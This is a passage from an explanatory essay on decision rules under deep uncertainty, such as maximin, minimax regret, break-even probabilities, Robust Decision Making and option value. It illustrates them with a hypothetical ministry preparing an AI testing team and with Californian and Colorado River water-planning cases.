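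Maximin is also sensitive to changes that should make no difference. If an ally promised help that would add 10 points to every action's score in the fast scenario, broad preparation's worst score would rise to 50 and it would become the maximin choice.

Satisficing means setting a minimum and choosing the action that reaches it in the most scenarios, much as RAND's analysts counted cost overruns for the Californian water plan. The method suits officials with a real threshold to meet, such as keeping hospitals open. If the minimum is arbitrary, the result is too, because a minimum of 45 favours the emergency programme, 70 favours broad preparation and 80 favours waiting. Satisficing also doesn't account for how far an action falls short. With a minimum of 50, all three actions tie because each passes in two scenarios, even though waiting scores 5 where it fails and the emergency programme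 scores 45.

In *A Class of Criteria for Decision-Making under Ignorance* (1951), the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested scoring each action by a weighted average of its best and worst results. The weight on the best result, α, ranges from 0 (maximin) to 1 (pure optimism). In the table, the emergency programme scores highest if α is below 0.5, broad preparation from 0.5 to 0.7, and waiting above 0.7. Research cannot show a minister which value to use, because α reflects temperament rather than evidence.

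Hurwicz's rule takes no account of results between the best and the worst. If broad preparation scored 41 in the middle scenario instead of 75, its Hurwicz score would stay the same. Hurwicz proved that any rule must have this blind spot if it meets four conditions, which *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, presents in simplified form:

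- Preferences are consistent, so that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.
- An action that does at least as well as another in every scenario ranks at least as high.
- It does not matter which scenarios carry which scores, because nobody may treat one scenario as likelier than another.
- Merging two scenarios makes no difference to a comparison if each action scores the same in both.

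The proof uses an action with scores of 45, 60 and 70. It ranks no lower than (45, 45, 70) and no higher than (45, 70, 70). By the third condition, we can reorder (45, 70, 70) as (70, 70, 45). We can then merge the first two scenarios, which leaves (45, 70) and (70, 45). These contain the same scores in a different order, so they rank equally. The original action ranks between them, so it must rank equally too, which means the 60 has no effect on its rank.

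Equal weighting avoids this result only by breaking the merging condition, as the split scenario showed. Officials who judge each action by its own scores, and refuse to call any scenario likelier than another, must therefore accept either that dividing the scenarios differently can change their decision or that middling results count for nothing. One reader of the M-Phi post concluded that people who refuse to assign probabilities will have no adequate rule.

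### A rejected option can change the choice

Minimax regret avoids that dilemma by comparing each action's score with the best score available in the same scenario. The best scores are 70 in the fast scenario, 75 in the middle one and 90 in the slow one. An action's regret in a scenario is the best score minus its own.

| Action | Fast | Middle | Slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 65 | 20 | 0 | 65 |
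| Broad preparation | 30 | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Emergency programme | 0 | 15 | 45 | 45 |

The rule leads to broad preparation because its score is never more than 30 points below the best. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), and Sinn also credits Jürg Niehans, who published in 1948. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend it to elected decision-makers who may have to justify themselves afterwards. Regret measures how much better the ministry could have done, which is what people will ask at an inquiry.

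Now suppose somebody proposes a crash programme that would put nearly everything into preparing for fast progress and score 100, 20 and 10.

| Action | Fast | Middle | Slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 95 | 20 | 0 | 95 |
| Broad preparation | 60 | 0 | 15 | 60 |
| Emergency programme | 30 | 15 | 45 | 45 |
| Crash programme | 0 | 55 | 80 | 80 |

The emergency programme now has the smallest maximum regret. The crash programme comes third, and the scores of the original three actions have not changed.

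Critics call this a defect because a choice between broad preparation and the emergency programme should depend only on those two options. An official who wanted the emergency programme could get it chosen by adding a reckless proposal to the list that nobody intended to fund. The mathematician John Milnor compared the rules by the axioms they satisfy in *Games Against Nature* (1951). Under row adjunction, one of the standard axioms, adding an option must not change how the existing options rank against each other.

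Defenders answer that the crash programme is relevant even if nobody picks it, because it changes what the ministry could have achieved. Suppose the ministry prepares broadly and progress turns out to be fast. If only the other three actions had been available, it would fall 30 points short of the best result. If it had also turned down the crash programme, which would have scored 100, it would fall 60 points short, and the minister would have to explain why.

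This answer is convincing only if the ministry could have adopted the crash programme. If parliament would never have paid for it, no inquiry could fairly blame the minister for rejecting it, so it should not be in the table. Officials can guard against manipulation by fixing the list of actions before anyone scores them. They can also remove each losing option in turn and see whether the winner changes.

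The crash programme also reveals a flaw in Hurwicz's rule. The rule ranks the programme above waiting at every value of α, because its best score is higher (100 against 90) and so is its worst (10 against 5). Yet waiting scores 35 points higher in the middle scenario and 80 points higher in the slow one.

### Break-even probabilities

Officials who cannot agree on a probability can often agree on which side of a line it falls. To find the line, set the middle scenario and the crash programme aside and call the chance of fast progress p, so that slow progress has a chance of 1 − p. The expected scores are:

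- Wait: 5p + 90(1 − p) = 90 − 85p
- Broad preparation: 40p + 75(1 − p) = 75 − 35p
- Emergency programme: 70p + 45(1 − p) = 45 + 25p

Waiting and broad preparation tie when 90 − 85p = 75 − 35p, which gives p = 0.3. Broad preparation and the emergency programme tie when 75 − 35p = 45 + 25p, which gives p = 0.5. Waiting is therefore best when p is below 0.3, broad preparation when p is between 0.3 and 0.5, and the emergency programme when p is above 0.5.

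Two advisers who put the probability of fast progress at 5% and 25% don't need to resolve their disagreement, since both should favour waiting. Advisers at 25% and 35% should favour different actions, but the wrong choice would make little difference. Even if 35% is correct, waiting loses only 2.5 points compared with broad preparation. If one adviser is at 10% and another at 90%, a mistake could matter much more, because waiting loses 54 points if 90% is correct. The ministry should look for evidence that could settle this last disagreement and not try to resolve the other two.

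Including the middle scenario again strengthens the case for broad preparation, which is the best action in that scenario. If the middle scenario has a one-in-three chance, broad preparation is best when the chance of fast progress is between about 7% and 42%. If the middle scenario's chance is above about 43%, waiting is never best.

The lines also move when the scores change. In the two-scenario version, if a cheaper design added 10 points to the emergency programme's score in both scenarios, the programme would be the best choice above a probability of 33% instead of 50%. Officials who have been arguing about AI timelines may find that the cost estimate mattered more.

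Lempert and colleagues describe a case in which this approach influenced the US Congress. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. In 2002 the federal government promised to compensate insurers for losses from very large attacks if they offered cover again. By 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew the scheme. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury expected renewal to cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack if the scheme ended.

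RAND analysts asked instead which assumptions would make renewal the cheaper option. They varied 17 assumptions and found that the two most important were the likelihood of an attack causing losses above $40 billion and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would cover. At almost any share above zero, the two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion. Members only had to decide whether it was believable that a future Congress would cover none of those losses, without forecasting the exact share. They renewed the scheme.

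### Whether every choice implies a probability

The break-even lines give some support to Bayesians, who treat all uncertainty as a matter of probability. A minister who accepts the two-scenario table and decides to wait is acting as if the chance of fast progress were below 30%, even if the minister claims to have no view. Bayesians think it is better to state the number openly so that others can challenge it.

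In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage showed that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms will choose as if maximising an expected value under some set of probabilities. One axiom requires people to rank all the actions consistently. Another requires people comparing two actions to disregard any scenario in which both have the same result. In *On rereading Savage*, Pawitan and Lee (2021) infer that people who accept the axioms must treat every uncertainty like ordinary probability.

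Critics can reject the axioms or deny that they apply to the case. Binmore points out that Savage himself thought it "preposterous" to use his theory outside what he called a small world, roughly one in which people can survey the relevant possibilities before they choose. The future of AI does not look like a small world, given how quickly the first British scenarios went out of date.

People's choices can also fail to match any probability. An official might prefer winning £100 if a fair coin lands heads to winning £100 if AI progress is fast, which implies that the chance of fast progress is below 50%. The same official might also prefer the coin bet to winning £100 if progress is not fast, which implies that the chance of fast progress is above 50%. Many people find both preferences reasonable because they know the coin's odds but not the odds of fast progress. Daniel Ellsberg used choices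 of this kind to challenge Savage in *Risk, Ambiguity and the Savage Axioms* (1961).

A Bayesian can reply that these preferences cost money. An official who holds both AI bets is certain to receive £100. If the official pays £1 to swap one for a bet on heads and another £1 to swap the other for a bet on tails, the official is still certain to receive £100 but has spent £2. The reply has some force, but an official who saw both offers together would decline them. A ministry that makes many related decisions in separate departments may be more exposed to such losses, because nobody there sees all the bets at once.

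### Whether governments should act on the numbers

Even if a minister's choices imply a probability, a published estimate should not necessarily decide policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) start from the political premise that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They infer that a government must be able to justify any probability it acts on.

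They see only three ways of doing that. Forecasters can count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles human extinction by AI. They can calculate from a trusted model, as scientists partly can for asteroid strikes, but nobody has such a model of technological progress and government. Otherwise they can only offer their own judgement and point to a good forecasting record.

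A forecaster's good record is little evidence that their estimates of rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. Under one common scoring method, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better, and under another it would take about a trillion. A forecaster could therefore overestimate tiny risks a thousandfold and still have an excellent record. Estimates of AI risk also differ widely. In the tournament mentioned earlier, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

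In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the host of the podcast Doom Debates accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding basic Bayesian reasoning. That seems unfair, because they accept that a unique event can have a probability and argue only that nobody has justified one for extinction from AI. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) argues more convincingly that probabilities let others track who is accurate about AI progress, and that they complement scenarios. This is a good argument for forecasts that resolve within a few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour, but a much weaker one for forecasts of extinction. The ministry's question about fast or slow progress is more like a milestone forecast than an extinction forecast, provided that officials define "fast" precisely.

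Break-even reasoning can also narrow the disagreement about extinction. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk, and costs a thousandth of what extinction would destroy, is worth adopting if the risk is above 1%. That figure lies between the two medians, so the decision depends on whom the government believes. If the measure cost only a hundred-thousandth of the loss, it would be worth adopting above 0.01%, which is far below both medians. Governments can therefore take cheap precautions without settling the argument, but not expensive ones. The method fails for people who place an almost unlimited value on future lives, because any measure would then pass. Narayanan and Kapoor compare reasoning from such a value to Pascal's wager.

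They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They also expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk, which is a claim about likelihood. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that the risk could also turn out to be high, so a policy should have to help in that case too.

### Resilience as an alternative to probabilities

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that build resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. They call three groups of measures "no regret". The first protects democratic foundations such as the free press. The second builds technical expertise in government and makes developers more transparent. The third consists of direct defences, such as early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers.

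These measures would help whether or not AI turns out to be like earlier technologies, but they still involve regret in Savage's sense. A ministry with a fixed budget has to rank them, because money spent on early warning is not available for technical staff. The ranking may depend on how likely the ministry thinks each future is.

Narayanan and Kapoor also list measures that could backfire. For example, promoting competition through open models would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would pursue such measures cautiously for now and stay ready to change course. To a Bayesian, this is a bet on how likely superintelligence is. If promoting open models gains 10 points in a normal future and loses 90 in a superintelligent one, it makes sense only if the chance of superintelligence is below 10%. Being ready to change course should reduce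 the loss, but a government cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, 2026) relies on a burden of proof instead of a probability. It calls for stronger justification the more a measure acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Voluntary tests before a model's release need fairly little justification by this standard. The paper argues that restricting who can obtain powerful AI would gain a few months at most, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. It favors spending the effort on protecting hospitals, schools and power grids instead.

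They admit that the US government has done little of this so far and is not good at the cooperation between agencies that this work requires. A ministry comparing options should therefore score resilience by what the government is likely to deliver, and on American evidence that score might be low. A few months' delay could also help a good deal if defenders used the time well.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

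An official who could not defend an estimate of 37% might be able to defend a range of 20% to 60%. Theories of imprecise probability work with such ranges. Broad preparation is best at every probability between 30% and 50%, so officials whose whole range falls within those limits do not need to narrow it.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes one way to produce a range. Experts divide their view into evidence for an event, evidence against it, and ignorance, with the three parts adding up to 1. The range runs from the event's Belief, which is the evidence for it, to its Plausibility, which is 1 minus the evidence against it.

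Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side certainly has a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because all three hidden sides might have stars too. Someone asked for a single probability might reasonably answer 1/3, based on the visible sides alone. Similarly, an adviser who assigned 0.2 to evidence for fast progress, 0.4 to evidence against it and 0.4 to ignorance would give the ministry a range of 20% to 60%.

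Separating evidence from ignorance can show what people disagree about. In one study, a worried group put the risk of extinction from AI at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same Belief in extinction, 0.0005, if the sceptics assigned about 0.5 to evidence against it and the worried group only 0.0015. Nobody asked the groups for these values, so this is only a mathematical possibility, and Lohn thinks their arguments suggest that their Beliefs differed as well.

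Combining the views of several experts is harder. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe and treat the rest as unknown, their combined Belief is 32%. If they are instead 85% and 80% confident that there will be no catastrophe, the combined figure is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn also concedes that people with little practice in judging Belief and Plausibility may estimate them less accurately than probabilities.

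A range that crosses the break-even lines does not settle the choice by itself. Each of the ministry's three actions is best somewhere between 20% and 60%. One cautious rule is to choose the action whose lowest expected score within the range is highest. The lowest scores are 39 for waiting, 54 for broad preparation and 50 for the emergency programme, so the rule selects broad preparation. If the top of the range rises to 80%, the lowest scores become 22, 47 and 50, and the rule selects the emergency programme. The ministry's advisers may then argue about the top of the range, where they probably have the least evidence, unless the ministry can begin with part of a programme and expand it later.

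## Testing a plan against thousands of computed futures

A ministry can fill in a table of three actions and three scenarios by hand, but it has to pick the scenarios before it knows which futures would make its plans fail. In Robust Decision Making, a method developed at RAND, analysts start with a plan, run it through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, and then describe the ones in which it fails. Lempert and colleagues call this running the analysis "backward". The method needs a computer model of how the plan would work out, and AI policymakers mostly lack the kind of model that water engineers already have.

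### From a plan to its weak points

Officials and analysts first agree on four things: the uncertainties outside their control, the actions they could take, a model of how actions and uncertainties produce results, and a measure of success. For the ministry's testing team, the uncertainties might include when dangerous AI arrives and how long it takes to hire engineers. The actions might include starting early or borrowing staff from universities. The plan succeeds if the team is at work before dangerous AI exists.

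The computer then runs the plan through many combinations of assumptions. Ten uncertainties with five possible values each have nearly ten million combinations, so analysts usually run a sample spread across the full range. They don't need to say how likely each combination is.

The next step is scenario discovery, a statistical search for a few simple conditions that separate the futures where the plan fails from those where it succeeds. The result might be "AI arrives before 2031 and hiring takes more than two years". This is a scenario in a narrower sense than the British government's stories, because it describes the weakness of one particular plan and would be different for another.

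Officials revise the plan to address the weakness, run the new version through the same futures, and compare what the two versions achieve and cost. They repeat this until they are willing to accept the remaining failures. Likelihood matters at this stage, because officials will accept a failure more readily if its conditions seem unlikely. But they now have to judge only a few specific conditions instead of the whole future of AI.

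### How PRIM trims the box

The usual search algorithm is PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method. Each simulated future is a point in a space with one dimension for every uncertainty, and PRIM starts with a box around all the points. At each step, it tries several slightly smaller boxes and keeps the one that most increases the concentration of the outcomes the analyst is looking for, according to the documentation for TMIP-EMAT, a software tool for transport planners.

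Suppose the ministry's plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, or 20%. PRIM might test removing the 100 futures in which AI arrives latest. If the plan fails in only two of those, the remaining box has 198 failures in 900 futures, or 22%. Removing the 100 futures with the quickest hiring instead might remove ten failures and leave 190 in 900, or about 21%. PRIM would make the first cut, because it leaves the higher failure rate, and then repeat the comparison. After about 16 cuts, each removing a tenth of the remaining futures, the box would hold roughly 180 futures. The method is called "patient" because small cuts make it less likely that an early mistake discards a large group of failures.

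Two numbers describe how good the final box is. Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside it, and density is the share of futures inside it that are failures. If a box of 180 futures holds 150 of the 200 failures:

- Coverage = 150 ÷ 200 = 75%
- Density = 150 ÷ 180 = 83%

The box therefore misses a quarter of the futures in which the plan fails, and it includes 30 in which the plan does not fail. Trimming the box further might leave 100 futures, 95 of them failures. Density would rise to 95%, but coverage would fall to 47.5%, so a ministry that prepared only for the futures in this smaller box would overlook more than half of the failures.

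A box can also be too complicated to use. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to free software for this kind of analysis, gives an example in which 89 of 882 runs are cases of interest. PRIM's first box contains 45 runs, all of them cases of interest, so its density is 100% and its coverage is 51%. But it restricts six inputs at once. A minister is unlikely to remember six conditions, and with only 45 runs in the box, some of the conditions may be accidents of the sample. Analysts often drop a condition or two and accept a lower density.

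### What broke the Californian water plans

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency's 2005 plan overran its costs in nearly 120 of 200 futures. The agency's region in Southern California was changing quickly from farmland to suburbs, and it planned to meet the extra demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. The analysts varied six uncertain quantities, covering the climate, how well the agency carried out its own projects, the price of imported water and the spread of water-saving technology.

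According to Lempert and colleagues, the plan became too expensive only when three things happened together: precipitation fell by at least 10%, the share of it that soaked into the region's aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imports by more than expected. This is more useful than a warning that climate change threatens the plan, because managers could watch for these conditions and look for ways to keep them from occurring together.

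However, Lempert and colleagues report neither coverage nor density for this combination. The plan fails in well over half of the sampled futures, so either all three conditions held in a large share of the sample, or they don't explain every failure. In the first case, the count of 120 is a poor guide to the real danger. In the second, managers who watched only for these conditions could still be surprised.

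The agency's managers then asked which improvements they had to make at once and which could wait. Making every improvement immediately would have removed almost all of the failures, but it was the hardest option to carry out. They chose an adaptive plan, with early spending on recycling and storage, as a compromise between difficulty and risk. Lempert and colleagues say that even ratepayers who doubted climate change supported the plan. They developed the method, so they are not neutral judges of its success, but the agency did use RAND again. Inland Empire Utilities Agency's *2019 IEUA Climate Change Action Plan* (2019) includes a RAND memorandum on options for climate resilience.

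RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* gives enough figures to check how well the boxes fit. Metropolitan sells water wholesale to member agencies that serve about 19 million customers. The study combined 101 climates with four patterns of population and water use, three assumptions about groundwater, two about pumping rules in northern California, and two about whether a large water project called WaterFix would be built. This made 101 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 4,848 futures. The study counted Metropolitan's plan as failing in a future if shortages above a small threshold occurred more than 10% of the time before 2035.

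The plan failed in 565 of the 2,424 futures that included WaterFix, which were half of all the futures. The first box had one condition, high growth in population and water demand, and the plan failed in 58% of the futures that met it (the box's density). A quarter of the futures had high growth, so the box held about 350 failures, or roughly 62% of the total (its coverage). The second box applied to two patterns of more moderate growth, under which the plan usually failed if Southern California became even slightly drier and warmed by more than about 2.5°F, unless much wetter weather in the other source regions made up for it. This box had a density of 65% and contained more than half of the failures that the first box had missed.

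The plan succeeded in 42% of the high-growth futures, because more rain fell in all the supply regions. Yet according to the case study's closing summary, high growth makes the plan vulnerable "across all future climate conditions". A manager who read only the summary might conclude that the climate didn't matter once growth was high.

The boxes also assume that WaterFix succeeds, but its permit application has since been withdrawn because of political and scientific concerns, and another proposal is being developed. The work is still useful because the analysts also ran the futures without WaterFix, and found the plan much more vulnerable. They proposed tracking temperature, rainfall and demand to see whether the region was moving towards one of the boxes, but did not design a better plan.

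### A robust plan that nobody agreed on

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people, and the rules for running its two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) describes how this federal agency tested possible replacement rules by running each set through 1,200 futures. Each future combined one of 400 sequences of river flow with one of three starting levels for the reservoirs. The agency did not assign probabilities to the futures because scientists don't agree on how likely each flow sequence is.

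Reclamation's staff applied PRIM to one measure of river flow at a time, so that states, tribes and farmers could understand the results. Under one proposal, Lake Powell is likely to fall below 3,500 feet, just above the minimum for generating electricity, if the river averages less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over any ten years. From 2012 to 2021 it averaged 11.8 million. The proposal would probably fail if those flows recurred, and people can see this without trusting a climate forecast.

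The analysis was also unusually open. By November 2025, 791 people had registered for an online version, and users had designed 356 strategies of their own. Yet the seven states that share the river didn't agree on long-term rules. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the final statement from July, concludes that the existing rules are "not robust enough" and names as its preferred option a ten-year framework that leaves room for a later agreement. It also warns that even unprecedented cuts in deliveries may not stabilise the reservoirs in very dry futures.

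The states evidently had access to the analysis and still disagreed. They had to decide who would go without water, and a better description of the drought does not settle that. Governments bargaining over limits on AI development would have the same difficulty, even if they agreed on exactly which futures were dangerous.

### What the method would need for AI

No published study appears to have taken an AI policy through the whole cycle of testing, scenario discovery and revision. People working on AI governance have proposed doing so, and the software is free, but they lack a model that connects AI progress to the results a government cares about.

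Takeoff models are the nearest candidates for this kind of test. Tom Davidson's 2023 model links the computing power used in training to the share of tasks AI can perform, and allows for AI speeding up further research. Its inputs include the computing power that AGI would require, growth in spending on chips, and how quickly research gets harder. The AI Futures Project's model is similar in scope. Simpler compute models project the supply of chips, electricity and money, but not what the resulting AI could do. Epoch AI's GATE model combines a compute model with a model of economic growth, which adds assumptions about how easily AI can replace workers and how much firms will invest.

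Engineers can test a reservoir model by feeding it past river flows and checking whether its lake levels match the recorded ones, but nobody can test a model of a period in which AI does most AI research this way, because no such period has occurred. Early tests are not reassuring either. In August, even the most aggressive runs of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that the group inferred in November.

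That result looks bad for a forecast, but it would matter less in a stress test. If even a few of the simulated futures contained the speed-up, the search for failures would have included them, and a ministry might have learned in August that its plan would fail in them. It is a more serious problem for a stress test if the range of inputs or the structure of the model rules out what later happens.

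The models also produce only dates and growth rates, while the ministry needs to know things such as whether a testing team will have a secure building. The ministry would have to add its own model, which could be very simple. Suppose it starts building the team in January 2027. Setting it up takes between one and five years, and a budget dispute may add another two. Dangerous AI arrives in January of some year from 2027 to 2046. In whole years, this gives 5 × 2 × 20 = 200 futures, and the team is late in 40 of them.

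A box with the single condition "AI arrives before 2031" contains 40 futures, of which 33 are failures. Coverage and density are both 82.5%. Suppose the ministry adds to its plan an interim team of borrowed staff who can start within a year, whatever happens to the budget. Failures drop from 40 to 10, and in all 10 the AI arrives in January 2027. Preventing the budget dispute would leave 30 failures, so officials with time for only one of these measures should probably borrow the staff, unless an interim team would be much less capable.

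A spreadsheet can do all of this. It uses no theory of AI progress and leaves out how other people respond to the plan. A drought doesn't get worse because a water agency has prepared for it, but an AI company might release a model early to avoid a new testing rule, or keep its best system in-house longer. A serious model of AI policy would need rules for how companies and rival governments behave, and experts disagree about those at least as much as about timelines.

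### Thousands of runs of a poor model

Proponents usually say that the runs explore assumptions and make no prediction, in reply to the obvious objection that running a poor model thousands of times only makes its errors look scientific. Lempert and colleagues treat a model as "mapping assumptions to consequences", and *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) presents the method as a way to improve decisions rather than predictions.

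The reply works for some of the method's results but not others. In the ministry's spreadsheet, the team is late in 40 of 200 futures, or 20%. If officials extend the range of arrival dates to 2066, the team is late in 40 of 400 futures, or 10%, although nobody has learned anything about AI. The percentage is therefore not a probability. But the box stays the same, because AI that arrives before 2031 still accounts for 33 of the 40 failures, and it is still the condition the ministry should think about.

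Counts of failures can mislead even when officials use them only to compare plans. The Bureau of Reclamation ranks its options by the percentage of futures in which each meets a goal, and stresses that the ranking is relative. But this method gives every simulated future the same weight, so the ranking can depend on which futures are in the sample. Adding more late arrival dates to the ministry's sample, for example, would favour plans that save money when AI is slow. Analysts can check for this by changing the sample to see whether the ranking changes.

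Varying a model's inputs does not help if the relationships in the model are wrong. Water planners disagree about future rainfall, but they broadly agree on what happens to a reservoir when more water leaves than enters. AI modellers disagree about the relationships too. Some expect automated research to keep accelerating, while others expect shortages of computing power to hold it back, and varying the inputs to one side's model will not reproduce the other side's view.

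Analysts should therefore test a plan in rival models as well as with many inputs. If the interim team does well in every model, the ministry can set it up without waiting for the modellers to agree. If the team is worthwhile in one model and a waste of money in another, more runs of either model won't settle whether to set it up. The ministry would do better to find out how much of the team it can set up now and still afford to close later.

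## Acting early, waiting, or starting small

A ministry can justify starting a testing team on little evidence if it could cheaply close the team half-built. High closing costs are a reason to wait, because the ministry will know more about AI next year. Economists have a method for valuing that extra knowledge, which also helps identify cases where waiting is a mistake.

### What waiting is worth

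Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a society should build on wild land if it can't restore the land afterwards and doesn't yet know how much people will come to value it. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, asked a similar question about companies building factories. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proved that the two approaches calculate the same quantity, usually called option value.

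Suppose a computing centre for the testing team costs 50, and the ministry gets nothing back if it closes the centre. The centre is worth 100 if AI progress is fast and 20 if it is slow, and the two are equally likely. Building now brings an average of 60 for a cost of 50, a gain of 10. If the ministry waits a year and learns the pace of progress, it builds only if progress is fast. It then gains 50 half the time, or 25 on average.

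- Option value = average gain from choosing after learning − best average gain from choosing before learning = 25 − 10 = 15

Option value is never negative, because a ministry that learns nothing useful can still do what it would have done anyway. It is zero if the ministry learns nothing during the year or can't act on what it learns.

This calculation leaves out the harm the centre would prevent in its first year. If that harm exceeds 15, the ministry should build now, even though it may later regret doing so.

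Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone acts. Some information about AI does arrive that way, since officials can read about new models without owning a computer. But the ministry won't know how long it takes to vet engineers, or whether AI companies will hand over a model for testing, until it tries.

### When waiting is a mistake

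*Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes two irreversible mistakes a government can make when deciding whether to limit pollution. It can spend money it can't recover on controls for pollution that proves harmless, which is a reason to wait, or it can allow pollution that does severe and permanent damage, which is a reason to act early. An ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits doesn't account for either kind of irreversibility.

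In several of the climate studies that Pindyck reviews, the case for waiting is stronger because temperatures rise slowly enough for a later government to catch up. Studies that include a possible catastrophe can favour earlier and deeper cuts in emissions, but only if emissions strongly affect the chance of catastrophe. Pindyck concluded that research had not yet settled whether to act early or wait. According to an exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while early action is better when people learn slowly and tipping points may come soon.

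AI is probably closer to the second case. Planners learn a lot about AI every year, but much of what they most need to know stays inside companies. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until events are under way. In his essay for Forethought, he warns that governments will by then have little left except blunt, knee-jerk responses.

The climate studies' condition about catastrophes also matters for AI. A small country's spending may do nothing to prevent an accident at a Californian AI company, however terrible, so that country should spend its money on limiting the damage at home.

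Waiting can also be a mistake when the harm is still years away, if preparation takes longer than the warning. Lead time is how long a measure takes to become effective once started. Warning time is the time between recognising a sign and the harm it signals. The ministry's testing team has a lead time of four years, so if officials start setting it up when they recognise a sign one year before the harm, it will be three years late. If they do the slowest three years of work in advance, they can safely wait for the sign before doing the rest. Warning time only starts when officials accept that the sign is real, though, so six months of argument would halve it.

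### Starting small

Suppose there is a 30% chance of fast AI progress, which would cost an unprepared country 100. Full preparation now costs 20 and prevents the whole loss. If the ministry waits for signs of fast progress and then spends 20, it prevents only a fifth of the loss, because most of the work takes too long to finish in time. Under a staged plan, the ministry spends 6 now on the items that take longest to build, such as a secure site, and another 20 if signs appear. Because of the early work, the later spending prevents 90% of the loss.

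| Plan | Cost now | Later cost if progress is fast | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never prepare | 0 | 100 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |
| Prepare fully now | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Wait for signs | 0 | 20 + 80 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |
| Start small, late scaling prevents 90% | 6 | 20 + 10 | 6 + 0.3 × 30 = 15 |
| Start small, late scaling prevents 40% | 6 | 20 + 60 | 6 + 0.3 × 80 = 30 |

Waiting for signs is no better than never preparing, because the ministry spends 20 to prevent a loss of 20. The staged plan is cheapest on average. It costs the country 36 if progress is fast, compared with 20 for full preparation, but in the other 70% of cases the ministry spends only 6. With these figures, it is the best plan whenever the chance of fast progress is between about 9% and 47%, a range that includes the estimates of many people who disagree about timelines.

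The staged plan's advantage depends on how well late scaling works. If late scaling prevents a share x of the loss, the plan costs 6 + 0.3 × (20 + 100 − 100x), which is less than 20 only if x is above about 73%. A ministry that finishes its secure site but still needs 18 months to vet engineers might prevent much less than that, and could pay as much as if it had waited. So before it chooses a staged plan, it should list everything the full programme needs and identify the items that take longer than the likely warning. These may be dull items, such as procurement rules, and a visible pilot might include none of them.

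The example also assumes that signs appear only when progress is fast. If false alarms set off the second stage in more than about a third of the futures where progress is slow, preparing fully now would be cheaper than preparing in stages.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares deploying AI now, running a pilot and waiting. Tewari works at a venture investment firm and models firms, but a tax office has much the same choice. Suppose the benefit of using AI equals the office's capability multiplied by the AI's quality. The office's capability is 5, next year's AI will have a quality of 10 or 4 with equal probability, and full deployment costs 40. If the office waits, it will deploy only if the quality is 10, and gain 5 × 10 − 40 = 10 half the time, or 5 on average. A pilot that raised its capability to 6 would increase that average gain to 10, so the pilot is worth running if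 it costs less than 5.

If the future is less certain, with a quality of either 12 or 2, the average is still 7, but waiting is now worth 10 and having done a pilot is worth 16. The office should therefore be willing to pay up to 6 for the pilot. In Tewari's model, greater uncertainty makes both waiting and piloting more attractive but doesn't change the value of full deployment today. Faster expected progress can also be a reason to delay full deployment, if a system installed today would benefit little from later improvements. Modular systems, whose parts the office can replace as AI improves, reduce that problem. A testing team could apply the same idea by building a site that works with several companies' hardware.

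Tewari's firm has no competitors and suffers no harm while it waits, so the case for pilots applies to governments better than the case for waiting does.

Tewari also cites management research to caution that a staged project is a real option only if its downside is limited and somebody will actually decide later whether to continue. Governments often find it hard to close pilots that have staff and local supporters. In the ministry's example, if the second stage goes ahead regardless of the signs, the expected cost rises from 15 to 29, almost as much as never preparing. The ministry could reduce this risk by hiring the first staff on fixed-term contracts and requiring a new vote in parliament for the second stage.

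### Whether to favour early dates

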